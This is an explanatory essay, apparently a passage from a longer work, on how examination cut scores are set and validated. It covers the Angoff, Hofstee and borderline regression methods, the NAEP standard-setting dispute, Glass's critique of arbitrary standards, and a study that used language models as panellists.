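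The *borderline group* method sets the cut score at the median score of the candidates whom judges consider borderline. It is easy to explain, but there may be very few such candidates. Judges also tend to put candidates in the borderline group when they don't know them well enough to decide.

Medical schools often use *borderline regression* to get round the shortage. In a practical examination, students perform a task at each of several stations, such as examining an actor who plays a patient. The examiner marks the student against a checklist and also gives an overall rating, for example 1 for a fail, 2 for borderline, 3 for a pass and 4 for good. The school then fits a straight line to all the students' marks and ratings, and uses the mark that the line predicts for a rating of 2 as the cut score.

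Suppose 100 students attempt a station worth 20 marks, and the fitted line is:

predicted mark = 6 + 3 × overall rating

The cut score is 6 + (3 × 2) = 12. Only four students were rated borderline, with marks of 9, 12, 15 and 16, so the borderline group method would have set the cut at their median of 13.5. If the examiner had rated the weakest of the four a fail, the median would have risen to 15. The regression line would barely have moved, because it also depends on the other 99 students.

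Borderline regression assumes that marks rise by the same amount with each step in the rating. If almost everyone at a station does well, the cut score depends on extending a line fitted to good students' results down to a level with hardly any data. The same examiner also gives both the mark and the rating, so an examiner who dislikes a student could lower both, and the two would still seem to agree.

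The Body of Work method applies the same approach to whole scripts. Judges first sort about 30 scripts into levels without seeing the marks. Suppose they all place scripts below 46 marks in the basic level and those from 61 to 71 in the proficient level, but disagree about those from 46 to 60. The cut must lie in that range, so they sort another 20 to 30 scripts from it to find the cut more precisely. The method suits essays and projects but is difficult to use with tests that contain only multiple-choice questions.

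### Hofstee's compromise

A panel can follow any of these methods carefully and still recommend a cut score that would fail most of the candidates. The Dutch psychologist Willem Hofstee proposed a method that takes account of both the required score and the failure rate. Each panellist answers four questions:

- What is the highest cut score you would accept, even if everyone reached it?
- What is the lowest you would accept, even if nobody did?
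- What is the highest failure rate you would tolerate?
- What is the lowest?

Suppose the panel's answers, on average, put the cut score between 50 and 70 marks and the failure rate between 10% and 30%. The organisers draw a line from the highest cut score and lowest failure rate (70 marks, 10%) to the lowest cut score and highest failure rate (50 marks, 30%). They then find where this line meets the actual failure rates for each possible cut score. The table shows this for an ordinary paper and a harder one.

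| Cut score | Failure rate on Hofstee's line | Actual failure rate, ordinary paper | Actual failure rate, harder paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30% | 6% | 17% |
| 55 | 25% | 12% | **25%** |
| 60 | 20% | **20%** | 36% |
| 65 | 15% | 32% | 50% |
| 70 | 10% | 45% | 64% |

Under Hofstee's method, the cut score on the ordinary paper is 60, and 20% of candidates fail. On the harder paper, the cut score drops to 55, and 25% fail. This result falls between keeping the cut at 60, which would have failed 36% of candidates on the harder paper, and failing exactly 20%, which would have lowered the cut to about 52.

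But the method lowers the cut score whether the paper was harder or the candidates were weaker. If the second group knew less, the board has lowered its standard for them. The method can also fail to produce a cut score. If 35% of candidates score below 50, the lowest acceptable cut score, more people fail than the panel will tolerate, and the line never meets the results.

In Beuk's method, which is similar, panellists give only a required score and an expected pass rate. If the required score would produce a different pass rate in the real results, the organisers adjust both figures, making the larger change to the one panellists disagreed about more.

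### What the professional Standards require

The main professional rules are in the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. Three American associations publish them jointly, one each for educational research, psychology and educational measurement (NCME). According to NCME's *Testing Standards* page, the current edition dates from 2014 and has been free to read since 2021. The Standards are not law, but people cite them in court cases and technical manuals, according to *Results of NCME Survey on Revisions to the 2014 Standards*.

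The 2014 Standards let a board choose its method but require it to document clearly how it set the cut score and why it used that method. The board should describe how it chose the panellists, their qualifications and training, and how far they agreed. It must also design the rating task so that panellists can make reasonable use of what they know. A board that asked practising nurses for thousands of probabilities in one afternoon would probably break this rule, even if every nurse was an expert.

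Where feasible, the board should also use evidence of how test scores relate to what the categories are meant to represent. If one category is "ready for college", for example, the board should look at how students with different scores later do at college. It should report how precise the scores are near the cut, since an error of two marks matters much more there than it does for someone 30 marks above. It should also estimate what percentage of candidates would get the same result if they took the test again.

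Cut scores still "embody value judgments as well as technical and empirical considerations", in the words of the 2014 edition, which the National Academies quote.

The Standards also warn against using scores for a purpose without first checking that they suit it. Cizek (2020), in *Analysis of Relationships Between Academic Performance Standards and Educational Adequacy*, relied on this warning as an expert witness in a lawsuit over Delaware's schools. The state had designed its tests and cut scores to measure what pupils had learned. Cizek argued that the percentage of pupils above a cut score should not be the sole or major evidence of whether the whole school system was adequate.

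For tests that people must pass to enter a profession, the Standards add a stricter rule. The pass mark should depend on the knowledge and skill that the job requires, and the board should not adjust it to control how many people pass. This rule is hard to reconcile with Hofstee's method, which uses a limit on the failure rate to help set the pass mark. A medical board could still treat a failure rate above Hofstee's limit as a warning that a paper was harder than its panel had realised, but lowering the pass mark just to bring the failure rate under 30% would break the rule.

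## How reliable are the cut scores that panels set?

Most specialists think there is no correct cut score, so a board can't check its own against one. It can check whether different panellists, more discussion or another method would produce roughly the same number. Consistent results don't prove that a cut score is good, but the board will struggle to defend its decision if a second panel would have passed many of the people the first one failed.

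### Disagreement between panellists

The *standard error of the cut score* estimates how much the cut score would vary if other comparable panels had set it. The simplest formula treats panellists like the people in an opinion poll, as a random sample from a large pool of suitable judges:

standard error = standard deviation of the panellists' totals ÷ √(number of panellists)

The five panellists who rated the invented nursing examination had totals of 3.90, 3.30, 4.50, 3.50 and 3.75 marks out of 6, with an average of 3.79. The squared distances from that average add up to 0.842. Dividing by 4 (one fewer than the number of panellists) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.459. The standard error is 0.459 ÷ √5 = 0.205 marks, or 3.4 percentage points.

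Statisticians often allow two standard errors either way, which here gives a range from 3.38 to 4.20. Since the board rounds up, the pass mark would be 4 at the bottom of that range and 5 at the top. A candidate with 4 marks passes under this panel but might fail under another equally good one.

The next table shows what would happen if more panellists took part and disagreed to the same extent.

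| Panellists | Standard error (marks) | Standard error (percentage points) | Two standard errors either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.205 | 3.4 | 3.38 to 4.20 |
| 10 | 0.145 | 2.4 | 3.50 to 4.08 |
| 20 | 0.103 | 1.7 | 3.58 to just under 4 |

Halving the error takes four times as many people. With 20 panellists, the pass mark is 4 across the whole range.

Real panels disagree about as much. In *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education*, Kassab, Shadan and colleagues (2026) had ten faculty members rate a 120-question examination at a medical school in the United Arab Emirates. The strictest judge's ratings implied a cut score of 81% and the most lenient judge's implied 59%. The average was 69.1%, with a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. Only one point separates the top five models on SecureBio's pathogen test, so a panel like this could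 not set a cut score precise enough to tell them apart.

### How many panellists are enough?

Experts recommend different panel sizes. *Standard setting* (George, Haque and Oyebode, 2006) lists recommendations of 5 to 10, 10 to 15, and 5 to 30 panelists, along with Cizek's advice to use as many as the budget allows.

Shulruf, Wilkinson and colleagues (2016), in *Insights into the Angoff method*, simulated 4,900 panels of between 5 and 80 judges. The researchers built a correct cut score into the simulation, so they could measure how far each panel missed it. On tests with more than ten questions, adding judges beyond 15 or 20 made little difference.

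Shulruf and colleagues also cite a much higher estimate, that a board picking judges at random from a large pool needs at least 87 of them to be 95% sure that the cut score is within one question of the pool's. The simple formula gives this figure when judges' totals have a standard deviation of about 4.8 questions. The ten judges in Kassab's study had a standard deviation of about 8.9 questions, so by the same formula that school would need about 300 judges.

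The two answers are compatible because adding judges beyond about fifteen reduces the error only slightly, but the remaining error may still be too large for the decision.

### What generalizability theory adds

*Generalizability theory* is a statistical method for working out how much each source of variation contributes to the total. Some judges are stricter than others on every question. Judges also disagree about particular questions, as when a pharmacologist thinks a question about drugs is easy and a biochemist doesn't. The simple formula doesn't separate these two sources of variation.

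Kassab and colleagues estimated both for their faculty panel, in squared percentage points. The variance from overall strictness was 52.6, and the variance from disagreement about particular questions was 209.5. With 10 judges and 120 questions:

standard error = √(52.6 ÷ 10 + 209.5 ÷ (10 × 120)) = √(5.26 + 0.17) = 2.33

Disagreement about particular questions is four times as large as the differences in judges' overall strictness, but it almost disappears when the school averages 1,200 ratings. Differences in strictness average out only with more judges, because a strict judge is strict on every question. Doubling the panel to 20 judges would reduce the standard error to 1.65, while doubling the test to 240 questions would reduce it only to 2.31.

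Researchers often also report a *generalizability coefficient*, which was 0.74 for this panel. It measures how consistently the panel ranks the questions from easy to hard, not how strict the panelists are, so the cut score can be very uncertain even when the coefficient is close to 1.

Neither formula accounts for a mistake that all the judges share. If everyone on a panel pictured a typical student instead of a borderline one, the standard error could still be small.

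### What happens between rounds

Panellist C in the nursing example lowered two ratings after seeing how candidates had done. This cut the panel's standard error from 0.205 to 0.149, about as much as adding four or five panellists would have. C had a good reason to change, but the standard error would have fallen by the same amount if C had only wanted to fit in with the other panellists.

The formula also assumes that panellists judge independently, which they no longer do after a discussion. If ten people all defer to the most confident speaker, the formula still counts them as ten independent opinions. *The influence of performance data on awarders' estimates in Angoff awarding meetings*, a Cambridge Assessment study, cites earlier warnings about this pressure to conform. Some researchers worry that the final standard may not reflect what the panellists really think.

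Shulruf and colleagues describe a study in which Brian Clauser and colleagues tested how discussion affects panellists' estimates. Panellists who discussed the questions without seeing any results agreed more closely afterwards, but their estimates were no closer to how candidates had performed.

Shulruf's simulation supports the same conclusion. The average error was 0.060 after the first round and 0.061 after the second, on a scale where individual judges' accuracy and strictness typically varied by about 1. Agreement within a panel explained only about 5% of the variation in its accuracy. However, the simulated second round only gave some judges more influence than others. It didn't include the kind of exchange that makes real discussion useful, such as a judge pointing out that a question has a misleading option.

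### Can panellists predict how borderline candidates will do?

*Teachers' Ability To Estimate Item Difficulty* (Impara and Plake, 1998) tested, under favourable conditions, whether people can make the predictions the Angoff method requires. It asked 26 sixth-grade teachers to predict how their own pupils, 724 in all, would do on a 50-question science test. The predictions were not very accurate for the pupils as a whole, and were worse for the borderline pupils. Panellists who have never met the candidates would presumably find the task harder.

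Panellists' own knowledge affects their ratings too. Margolis, Clauser and colleagues (2015) had judges answer 45 questions before rating them. Each judge expected less of candidates on the questions that judge had got wrong. A more knowledgeable panel might therefore set a higher cut score for the same job.

Panellists who are shown real results to help them set cut scores may rely on those results too much. In *Judges' Use of Examinee Performance Data in an Angoff Standard-Setting Exercise*, Clauser, Mee and Baldwin (2009) gave judges for a medical licensing examination accurate data on some questions and altered data on others. The judges changed their ratings substantially in both cases. They should have changed them less in response to the altered data if they were checking it against their own understanding of the questions.

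*Implementing statistical equating for MRCP(UK) parts 1 and 2*, a study of a British examination for physicians, cites research in which judgments made without performance data were close to random. It also quotes a concern that judges who see the data may be replacing their own judgments with norm-referenced ones. Both points cast doubt on whether a panel can provide a fixed criterion independent of how other people perform.

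The British examiners had used a mixture of the Angoff and Hofstee methods, then switched to *statistical equating*, which adjusts each exam paper's pass mark so that it represents the same ability as on earlier papers. The new pass marks had higher predictive validity. But equating only maintains an existing standard, so somebody still has to set the first one.

### When a second panel does the work

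The most direct way to check a cut score's reliability is to have two panels set it. The testing company ACT did this in 1992, when it ran the cut-score studies for NAEP, the national assessment of American pupils. It divided the panellists into two groups that followed the same procedure, each with half of the questions. ACT made the halves as similar as it could.

The National Academies' *Reliability of the Achievement Levels* (2017) gives the results on the NAEP scale, on which pupils' mathematics scores have a standard deviation of about 40. With two groups, the standard error is half the difference between their cut scores. For Proficient mathematics in twelfth grade, the standard error was 0.25, so the cut scores were half a point apart. For Advanced reading in fourth grade, it was 8.76, so they were about 17.5 points apart.

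The average standard error was about 3 points in mathematics and 4 in reading, which is small compared with the differences between pupils. But two groups are too few to estimate the standard error well. Two panels can set similar cut scores by chance, and ACT probably would not have got the same 0.25 with another pair.

### When a board changes the method

In 1989, Richard Jaeger compared cut scores for 32 tests, drawn from 12 studies that had used more than one method on the same test. He divided each test's highest cut score by its lowest. The median ratio was about 1.5, so if one method set the cut score at 40 marks, another might set it at 60.

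That ratio exaggerates the effect of the method. It divides the highest score by the lowest, so ordinary disagreement would raise it above 1 even if every panel used the same method.

Bontempo, Marks and Karabatsos (1998), in *A Meta-Analytic Assessment Of Empirical Differences In Standard Setting Procedures*, tried to separate the two effects. They collected more than 90 comparisons of the Angoff method with other methods, from ten studies. In their first analysis, Nedelsky's method gave lower cut scores than Angoff's, and the borderline group method gave higher ones. But the results varied greatly even among comparisons of the same two methods, and when the researchers accounted for that variation, neither difference was statistically significant.

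In the studies compared, cut scores varied at least as much within a method as between methods. The evidence that different methods give the same cut score on average is weak, because there were few studies and many of the comparisons came from the same ones. There is stronger evidence that a board can't count on one method to give the same cut score twice.

When judges rate candidates instead of questions, the pass mark can depend partly on which candidates they rate. Livingston and Zieky, in *A Comparative Study of Standard-Setting Methods*, tried several methods at eight schools. The borderline group and contrasting groups methods gave similar pass marks where teachers considered about half the pupils competent, but the contrasting groups method gave different results where the proportions were less even.

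A panel's cut score can depend on what its judges are asked. In *Cut-scores revisited*, a medical education study, 17 judges suggested an average cut score of 60.5% for an examination when asked directly. The researchers also asked the same judges for the lowest score of a competent candidate and the highest score of an incompetent one, and calculated a cut score of 64.4% from the answers. The difference of 3.9 points was larger than the standard error of the direct suggestion, which was 2.8 points.

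### The dispute over the National Assessment

Critics attacked NAEP's 1992 cut scores mainly because the scores depended so much on which questions the panellists rated. NAEP's scale already accounts for question difficulty, so a panellist with one borderline pupil in mind should reach about the same cut score from easy questions as from hard ones. The panellists' cut scores instead differed between easy and hard questions, as these results for Basic mathematics in fourth grade show.

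| Questions used | Cut score | Pupils at or above it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 187.4 | 82% |
| Difficult | 205.8 | 66% |
| Multiple-choice | 190.8 | 80% |
| Short-answer | 218.3 | 52% |
| All questions marked right or wrong | 210.4 | 61% |
| Extended answers | 266.5 | 6% |

The first two rows suggest that panellists underestimated how much difficulty matters. They expected the borderline pupil to get fewer easy questions and more hard questions right than such pupils actually did. The large difference in the last two rows is harder to interpret, because the panel used the Angoff method for the right-or-wrong questions and chose sample answers for the others. But the panel used the Angoff method for both multiple-choice and short-answer questions, and the cut scores for those two types still differed by more than 27 points.

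Panellists also disagreed with each other. After three rounds in mathematics, the standard deviation of their individual cut scores was between 12.7 and 18.5 points. With a standard deviation of 14 points, the middle two-thirds of panellists spanned 28 points, about the difference between pupils at the 25th and 50th percentiles. In reading, despite discussion, their standards were further apart in the third round than in the first for four of the nine cut scores.

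The National Academy of Education's *Setting Performance Standards For Student Achievement* (1993) called the cut scores indefensible because of these inconsistencies. Its panel also objected that the cut scores were set before the final descriptions of each level had been agreed. In reading, it thought the people setting the cut scores had relied more on personal experience than on the official account of what the test covered. It advised the governing board not to report results by level until someone could explain the differences between question types.

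The board went ahead, combining the cut scores from the different question types into a weighted average and lowering the mathematics cut scores by one standard error. The critics thought this adjustment was misleading because it implied that the scores were more precise than they were. The size of the adjustment supports their view, since one standard error in mathematics was about 3 points on average, while the easy and difficult questions in the table gave cut scores 18 points apart.

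ACT had some evidence for its position. It classified 619 mathematics questions by the level at which panellists expected pupils to answer them correctly, and the classification matched pupils' actual results for 83% of the questions. The correlations between panellists' ratings and the statistical estimates ranged from 0.78 to 0.93. These figures are good evidence that the panellists could tell hard questions from easy ones, but weaker evidence that they expected the right amount of a borderline pupil. A panellist who rated every question 15 points too high would have the same correlation.

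Mark Reckase, who had helped to run the studies, disputed the charge that the Angoff task was impossible. He argued that teachers do complicated things every day, and that the complexity of a task affects how much training people need, not whether they can do it. The panellists had plenty of training and were confident that they had done the job well, and Reckase saw no solid evidence that they hadn't. Their confidence is weak evidence, though, because the teachers in Impara and Plake's study knew their pupils well and still made poor predictions.

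Edward Haertel, another measurement specialist, gave a reason why experience might not help. The borderline pupil is an imaginary child with exactly the skills in the official description. No real child fits that description exactly, so even a teacher who has taught thousands of children has never met one who does.

Haertel was less critical of the differences between question types. He noted that they appeared in several subjects and remained even when organisers pointed them out to panellists. The differences might not simply be mistakes, because different kinds of question might legitimately need different standards. According to the National Academies, there was still no definitive explanation more than 20 years later.

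In the *Conclusions and Recommendations* (2017) of their evaluation, the National Academies found that the board had chosen its panellists well, documented its work and followed the best practice of 1992. They also found considerable disagreement among panellists and inconsistent results across question types, which the board had not resolved before it published. They advised against replacing the cut scores for now, because that would break a 24-year record of progress, and recommended rewriting the descriptions to fit the scores.

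Both sides could find support in that evaluation. *National Assessment Governing Board Updates NAEP Achievement Levels*, published by NAESP, an American association of school principals, quotes a statement that the evaluation "solidified the achievement levels' value". The evaluation's official summary, however, recommends more work on whether the levels are valid. One suggestion in the National Assessment Governing Board's papers (2018) was to re-examine how panel size affects the standard error.

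The 1993 critics had also compared the cut scores with outside evidence, including teachers' classifications of their pupils and results on other tests, and concluded that the cut scores were very high. Evidence like this can reveal a mistake that every panellist shares, which agreement between panels cannot do.

### Mistakes near the cut score

Even a perfectly placed cut score will misclassify some people, because their test scores are uncertain too. A student's *true score* is the average mark they would get over many equivalent tests. The *standard error of measurement* is how far a single mark typically is from the true score. In the examination that Kassab and colleagues studied, students' marks had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points and a reliability of 0.91, where 1 means no measurement error. The standard error of measurement was therefore 15 × √(1 − 0.91) = 4.5 points.

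Suppose a very large pool of faculty would set the cut score at 69%. A student with a true score of 72% should then pass, and a student with a true score of 66% should fail. A panel of ten, with a standard error of 2.3 points, could easily set the cut score at 66.7% or 71.3%. The table shows each student's chance of getting the wrong result, assuming that measurement errors follow a bell curve.

| Cut score | Chance that the stronger student fails | Chance that the weaker student passes |
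|---|---|---|
| 66.7% | 12% | 44% |
| 69.0% | 25% | 25% |
| 71.3% | 44% | 12% |

The two errors combine to √(4.5² + 2.3²), or about 5.1 points. The stronger student's chance of failing, averaged over all the panels the school might have chosen, is about 28%. Measurement error alone would make it 25%, so the panel's error looks unimportant on average.

But the school uses only one panel. Measurement error helps some students and hurts others, but a cut score set too high makes every student near it more likely to fail. Retaking the test won't correct this if the school keeps the same cut score. If all the students' marks also follow a bell curve around the actual average of 74.6%, moving the cut score from 66.7% to 71.3% raises the failure rate from 30% to 41%.

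The medical school allowed for measurement error by subtracting one standard error of measurement from its cut score, which lowered it to about 64.7%. In the example, this reduces the stronger student's chance of failing to 5% but gives the weaker student a 61% chance of passing. An AI developer worried about false negatives could adjust its cut score in the same way.

### Language models as panellists

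Kassab and colleagues also had five language models do the same job as the ten faculty members. The models came from OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic. Each received the questions and answers, the students' past grades and the slides from the judges' training, and was told to act as a faculty expert.

The models' average cut score was 68.9%, almost the same as the faculty's 69.1%. The models also agreed with each other more closely than the faculty did, with cut scores between 66% and 72% and a standard error of 1.3 points. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.55 with how hard students found the questions, compared with 0.44 for the faculty. These correlations are based on the whole class, though, while Angoff ratings are meant to estimate how borderline students would perform.

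After adjustment for measurement error, the two panels' cut scores were 64.67% and 64.48%. On a 120-question examination, both require 78 correct answers, so each of the 73 students was bound to get the same result under either one.

The models' small standard error may also be misleading. The formula assumes independent judges, and models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes, as Kassab and colleagues acknowledge. They ran each model only once, so they couldn't tell how much its ratings would change on a second run. The paper is also inconsistent about which versions of some models they tested.

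The faculty and the models had the same grades, which could have pulled both towards the same answer. DeepSeek's model explicitly used the grades to identify borderline students. The training definition was also circular, because it described the borderline student partly as someone who struggles to score above the cut-off that the panel was supposed to work out. Kassab and colleagues recommend using models only to assist human judges. They suggest that future studies run each model more than once and compare its ratings with and without the grades.

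## Can a fixed criterion be set without comparing people?

Even if two panels set the same cut score, a candidate who just failed could still ask why it isn't a few marks lower. Glass argued that examiners have no good answer. His 1978 monograph in the *Journal of Educational Measurement* started a long dispute about whether absolute standards are possible.

### Why Glass thought cut scores were arbitrary

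Experts of the time would tell Glass that mastery meant 70% or 90% correct, without asking how hard the questions were. He illustrates the problem with two questions from the Stanford Reading Test, both about words spelled with "ir". Among second-graders, 88% could pick out "girl" from "goal" and "grill", but only 56% could pick out "firm" from "form" and "farm". A rule that pupils must get eight out of ten such questions right could be lenient or severe, depending on which words the test writer chose.

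Glass then examines six ways to set a cut score, and finds a problem with each.

| How the board sets the cut score | Glass's objection |
|---|---|
| Copy the performance of some group | This is a norm, not a criterion |
| Start at 100% and allow for mistakes | Nothing determines the size of the allowance |
| Match an existing standard, such as a licence | The licensing body had to choose its standard too |
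| Ask experts how a minimally competent person would do | Nobody can say where minimal competence begins |
| Minimise the cost of wrong decisions | Someone has to judge how bad each mistake is |
| Find the score that leads to the best later results | Someone has to judge how much each result matters |

His main target is minimal competence, the idea behind the Angoff, Ebel and Nedelsky methods. Whatever minimum typing speed above zero is set for secretaries, for example, some slower typists could still keep the job, so somebody must decide how many exceptions to tolerate. Toxicologists once had a similar concept, the "minimal lethal dose", meaning a dose just large enough to kill an animal of a given species. J. W. Trevan rejected it in 1927 because a slightly smaller dose would still kill some animals.

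James Block tried to set a standard by experiment instead of judgment. He taught matrix algebra to 91 eighth-graders and required different groups to reach 65%, 75%, 85% or 95% on a test. The 95% standard was best for learning, but the 85% standard was best for pupils' attitudes to algebra. Choosing between them depends on how much weight each outcome should get, which the experiment can't settle. Suppose that raising the standard from 85% to 95% adds 4 points to achievement and takes 3 points off attitude. The higher standard is better by a point if the two count equally, but worse by half a point if attitude counts one and a half times as much.

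Glass accepts that arbitrary decisions are sometimes necessary, but he considers them risky. In 1975, a Florida school district thought it was classing too many pupils, about 10%, as intellectually disabled. It replaced its old rule, an IQ below 75, with a definition that required low scores on several measures. Very few pupils met the new definition, so that September large numbers of those previously classed as disabled moved into ordinary classes, whose teachers had no training or materials for them. After a chaotic month, the district went back to the old rule. Glass would have cut the share of pupils classed as disabled to 7% or 8% and watched what happened.

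Glass therefore proposes judging change instead of absolute levels. People who can't agree on what reading score is good enough can still agree that a rise is good and a fall is bad. But he admits that the original problem returns, because someone must decide how large a fall calls for action. His proposal also works only if the starting point is tolerable. A trainee surgeon may have improved a great deal and still not be skilled enough to operate safely.

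### Popham, Hambleton and Block reply

Shepard reviewed the replies in *Standard Setting Issues and Methods* (1980). The most popular came from Popham, who pointed out that "arbitrary" has two meanings. It can describe a thoughtless or capricious decision, or any decision that depends on judgment. Popham thought cut scores were arbitrary only in the second sense, and that educators could still defend them. Hambleton and Block also acknowledged that every method involves judgment. American courts likewise object to unreasonable decisions but not to judgment in choosing among legitimate options, according to a legal review that Michael Kane cites in The Bar Examiner (2002).

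Popham's distinction is a good answer to the charge of carelessness, but it doesn't help much with Glass's other complaint, that equally careful people can choose very different standards. Glass cites a study in which the same eight judges set a cut score of 69% with Ebel's method and 46% with Nedelsky's. By his estimate, 7% of candidates would pass at the higher score and 63% at the lower one.

Hambleton replied that such gaps are predictable because each method defines mastery differently. Shepard found this unconvincing because the methods' users don't know about the differences. A school board that asks for a standard of "minimal competence" can't tell which definition it is getting.

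Popham, Hambleton and Michael Scriven also argued that flawed standards are better than none. If someone has to decide who passes, a reasonable test with an imperfect cut score may be fairer than an official's hunch. Shepard thinks this is true only if people would make pass-or-fail decisions even without the test, and if the benefits of a standard outweigh the harm of misclassifying people.

Whether those conditions hold depends on what the test is for. A licensing board needs a pass mark because it must pass or fail each applicant, but judging a school's teaching doesn't require one. If 10% of pupils fail reading and 35% fail mathematics, the school may teach reading better, or the reading test may have a more lenient pass mark. Average scores are more useful here because they also reflect progress by pupils far from the pass mark.

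This partly reconciles the two sides. Glass began his work with a grant to study standards for large-scale assessments, where judging change works fairly well. It works much less well for licensing, where the replies to him are strongest.

### Kane's three kinds of evidence

If all standards depend on judgment, a board needs a way to tell good judgments from bad ones. Kane (1994), in *Validating the Performance Standards Associated with Passing Scores*, identifies two assumptions behind any pass mark. One is that people who score above it probably meet the performance standard and people who score below it probably don't. The other is that the standard itself is reasonable for the decision. For example, a driving test might accurately identify people who can reverse a lorry around a corner, but that standard would be unreasonable for car drivers.

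Boards can check these assumptions with three kinds of evidence:

- **Procedural evidence** is about how the board set the pass mark. Reviewers look at whether the panellists were qualified, whether they understood the task, and whether the method suited the decision. For licensing, Kane prefers methods in which professionals judge real candidates' work.
- **Internal evidence** is about whether the results are consistent across judges, panels and questions. It can reveal confusion, but averages may hide it. Shepard warns that two panels can have the same average even though the people on each panel disagree profoundly.
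- **External evidence** comes from outside the study, such as results from another method, past pass rates, or what people already know about the candidates.

External evidence can expose a bad cut score even when the board has followed its method correctly. In New Jersey, researchers used the contrasting groups method to set a standard for an eleventh-grade mathematics test. The scores of pupils whom teachers considered competent overlapped so much with the other pupils' scores that the resulting cut score passed everyone, which made it useless for the state's purpose of finding pupils without basic skills. Expert committees have also set standards too high. Shepard quotes testing specialists who reported that their committees often chose levels that would have failed more than half the candidates, although all of them had completed accredited courses and supervised field work.

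However, external evidence usually depends on someone else's standard. The committees' critics assumed that most graduates of accredited courses were competent, which is partly a judgment about how good the courses were. Glass raises this objection to copying a licensing body's standard.

In *Standard Setting 101*, Kane and Kane (2018) compare choosing a pass mark with choosing a drug dose. In the easiest case, the drug does almost nothing until the dose reaches about 30, then quickly has its full effect, so the best dose is slightly above 30. If the effect builds gradually between 10 and 50, any dose from 30 to 40 might be reasonable. In the hardest case, the effect rises slowly over the whole range, so there is little indication of a best dose. They think most high-stakes examinations resemble the hardest case.

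Glass also thought that sharp bends in the curve would be rare, but Kane and Kane are less pessimistic. They conclude that evidence can rule out standards that are clearly too high or too low, and a board can then weigh the drawbacks of those that remain. The US National Institutes of Health did something similar in 1998, when it lowered the weight at which a person 5 feet 6 inches tall counts as overweight from about 170 pounds to 155. The change classified some 29 million more Americans as overweight. A committee had to judge where to set the threshold, but it had clinical evidence linking higher weights to illness.

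### How norms enter a fixed criterion

A standard set with the Angoff method may still depend on comparing people, even though the panel doesn't appear to compare candidates with each other. Panellists' ideas about what a borderline candidate can do come from people they have taught or worked with. *Standard Setting Methods Measurement Processes* describes the process as a way to measure panellists' mental picture of a student at the threshold. That picture might be different if they had known different students.

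This may have happened in New Jersey. By eleventh grade, many of the weakest pupils had dropped out. The pupils teachers now considered the weakest might have seemed borderline in a class that still included the dropouts. Teachers who thought they were judging competence may have been partly ranking the pupils who remained.

Shepard argues that any judgment about what is adequate depends on what other people can do. If everyone could derive the theory of relativity on the way to work, nobody would have considered Einstein a genius. The 1978 American guidelines on employment tests explicitly tie cut scores to "acceptable proficiency within the workforce". Kane's proposal to base licensing standards on what a profession accepts as adequate practice also depends partly on how its members currently work.

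Panels often see pass rates too, and sometimes those rates override the panel's judgment. Georgia designed a teacher test with minimal content, set the pass mark as low as it thought it could, and then subtracted three standard errors of measurement to be safe. Too few teachers passed to fill the available jobs, so the state discarded the standard and set another. The committee for an American landscape architecture examination switched from Angoff's method to Nedelsky's to raise the pass rate. These cases support Glass's claim that the supply of workers often determines licensing standards, though two examples can't show how common this is.

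A standard can be fixed even if the people who set it learned what to expect by comparing people. Suppose a panel bases its pass mark on this year's nurses and the board keeps the same mark next year. If all of next year's candidates are better, all of them can pass. In *Criterion-Referencing, Norm-Referencing, and the SAT*, Angoff (1974) compares the SAT scale to the inch, because people can relate either to their experience only if it stays the same.

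### How a criterion enters a norm

Comparisons with people also depend on prior judgments about what is good enough. California let students leave high school early if they matched the median graduating senior on a test. Hambleton and colleagues objected that passing depended on who else took the test. Shepard replied that it didn't, because the state had taken the median from a representative sample of seniors. The pass mark would stay the same even if an unusually strong group applied.

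Her defence shows that before the state could use the comparison, it had to choose a group (graduating seniors rather than, say, college students or working adults) and then a point within that group. Suppose the seniors' marks follow a bell curve with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. The pass mark would be about 50 at the 15th percentile, 60 at the median and 67 at the 75th percentile. Shepard thinks people would have considered the 15th percentile too generous and the 75th too demanding, since the law was meant to release students who knew the essentials. People could object in this way only if they already had some idea of what the essentials were.

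The data on seniors can show which mark corresponds to each percentile, but not which percentile is high enough. A board can't avoid arguing about absolute standards by choosing a reference group, because it still needs a reason to think that this group's performance is adequate for the purpose.

### When the criterion is a physical outcome

Most of these examples concern degrees of knowledge or skill. Kane thinks standards are easier to defend when they come from a well-defined real-world task and failing at it creates a specific risk. If workers regularly lift 50-pound boxes, an employer has a good reason to require that they can lift 50 pounds safely. By contrast, a high school graduate might need calculus or only basic arithmetic, depending on what they do next.

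A physical requirement still needs evidence that it relates to the job. Fire and police departments used to set minimum heights and weights, but American courts struck down many of these rules because employers hadn't shown that connection. Research on firefighting itself gave a better standard, an aerobic capacity of about 33.5 millilitres of oxygen per kilogram of body weight per minute. Whether an applicant meets it doesn't depend on how other applicants perform.

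Glass's objection about easy and hard questions is much weaker when the criterion is a physical outcome. "Eight out of ten" has no clear meaning until someone chooses the questions, but a 50-pound box weighs the same for everyone. The standard may still depend on facts about people. For example, a rule that lifeguards must be able to tow an unconscious swimmer has to account for how heavy swimmers are. But one lifeguard's result doesn't depend on how well other lifeguards do.

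Glass's objections to setting a cutoff are harder to answer. Everyone may agree that lifeguards must be able to bring a swimmer back, yet disagree about how far and how fast. Engineers can design a building for the typical earthquakes in its area, but someone must decide how much extra strength to pay for. Aerobic capacity declines with age, so a fire department may want recruits to exceed the minimum, and it has to choose by how much.

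An outcome can also be easy to recognize but hard to predict. In Trevan's example, it is clear whether an animal has died, but the dose that kills one may not kill another. Similarly, a lifeguard who can complete a certain rescue four times out of five has an 80% chance of passing a single trial, but only a 51% chance of passing three in a row (0.8³). Someone still has to decide how reliable a lifeguard must be.

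If a task has several parts, evaluators must also decide whether success in one part can make up for failure in another. Some licensing programmes identify errors so serious that anyone who makes one should fail, however well they do otherwise. *An Empirical Evaluation of Using Domain Critical Errors in a Performance Assessment* (Davis-Becker and Buckendahl, 2011) calls these "domain critical errors". Failing people for these errors removes the need to choose a total score, but experts have to judge which errors are critical.

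Cape Town's fire service has a more forgiving rule. Its test requires firefighters to complete six tasks, including dragging a hose, raising a ladder and rescuing a casualty, in under nine minutes. According to *Physical fitness, cardiovascular and musculoskeletal health, and occupational performance in firefighters*, someone who fails one task can still count as competent overall but must pass that task at the next assessment. Even a test that closely resembles the job therefore needs a time limit and a rule for partial failure.

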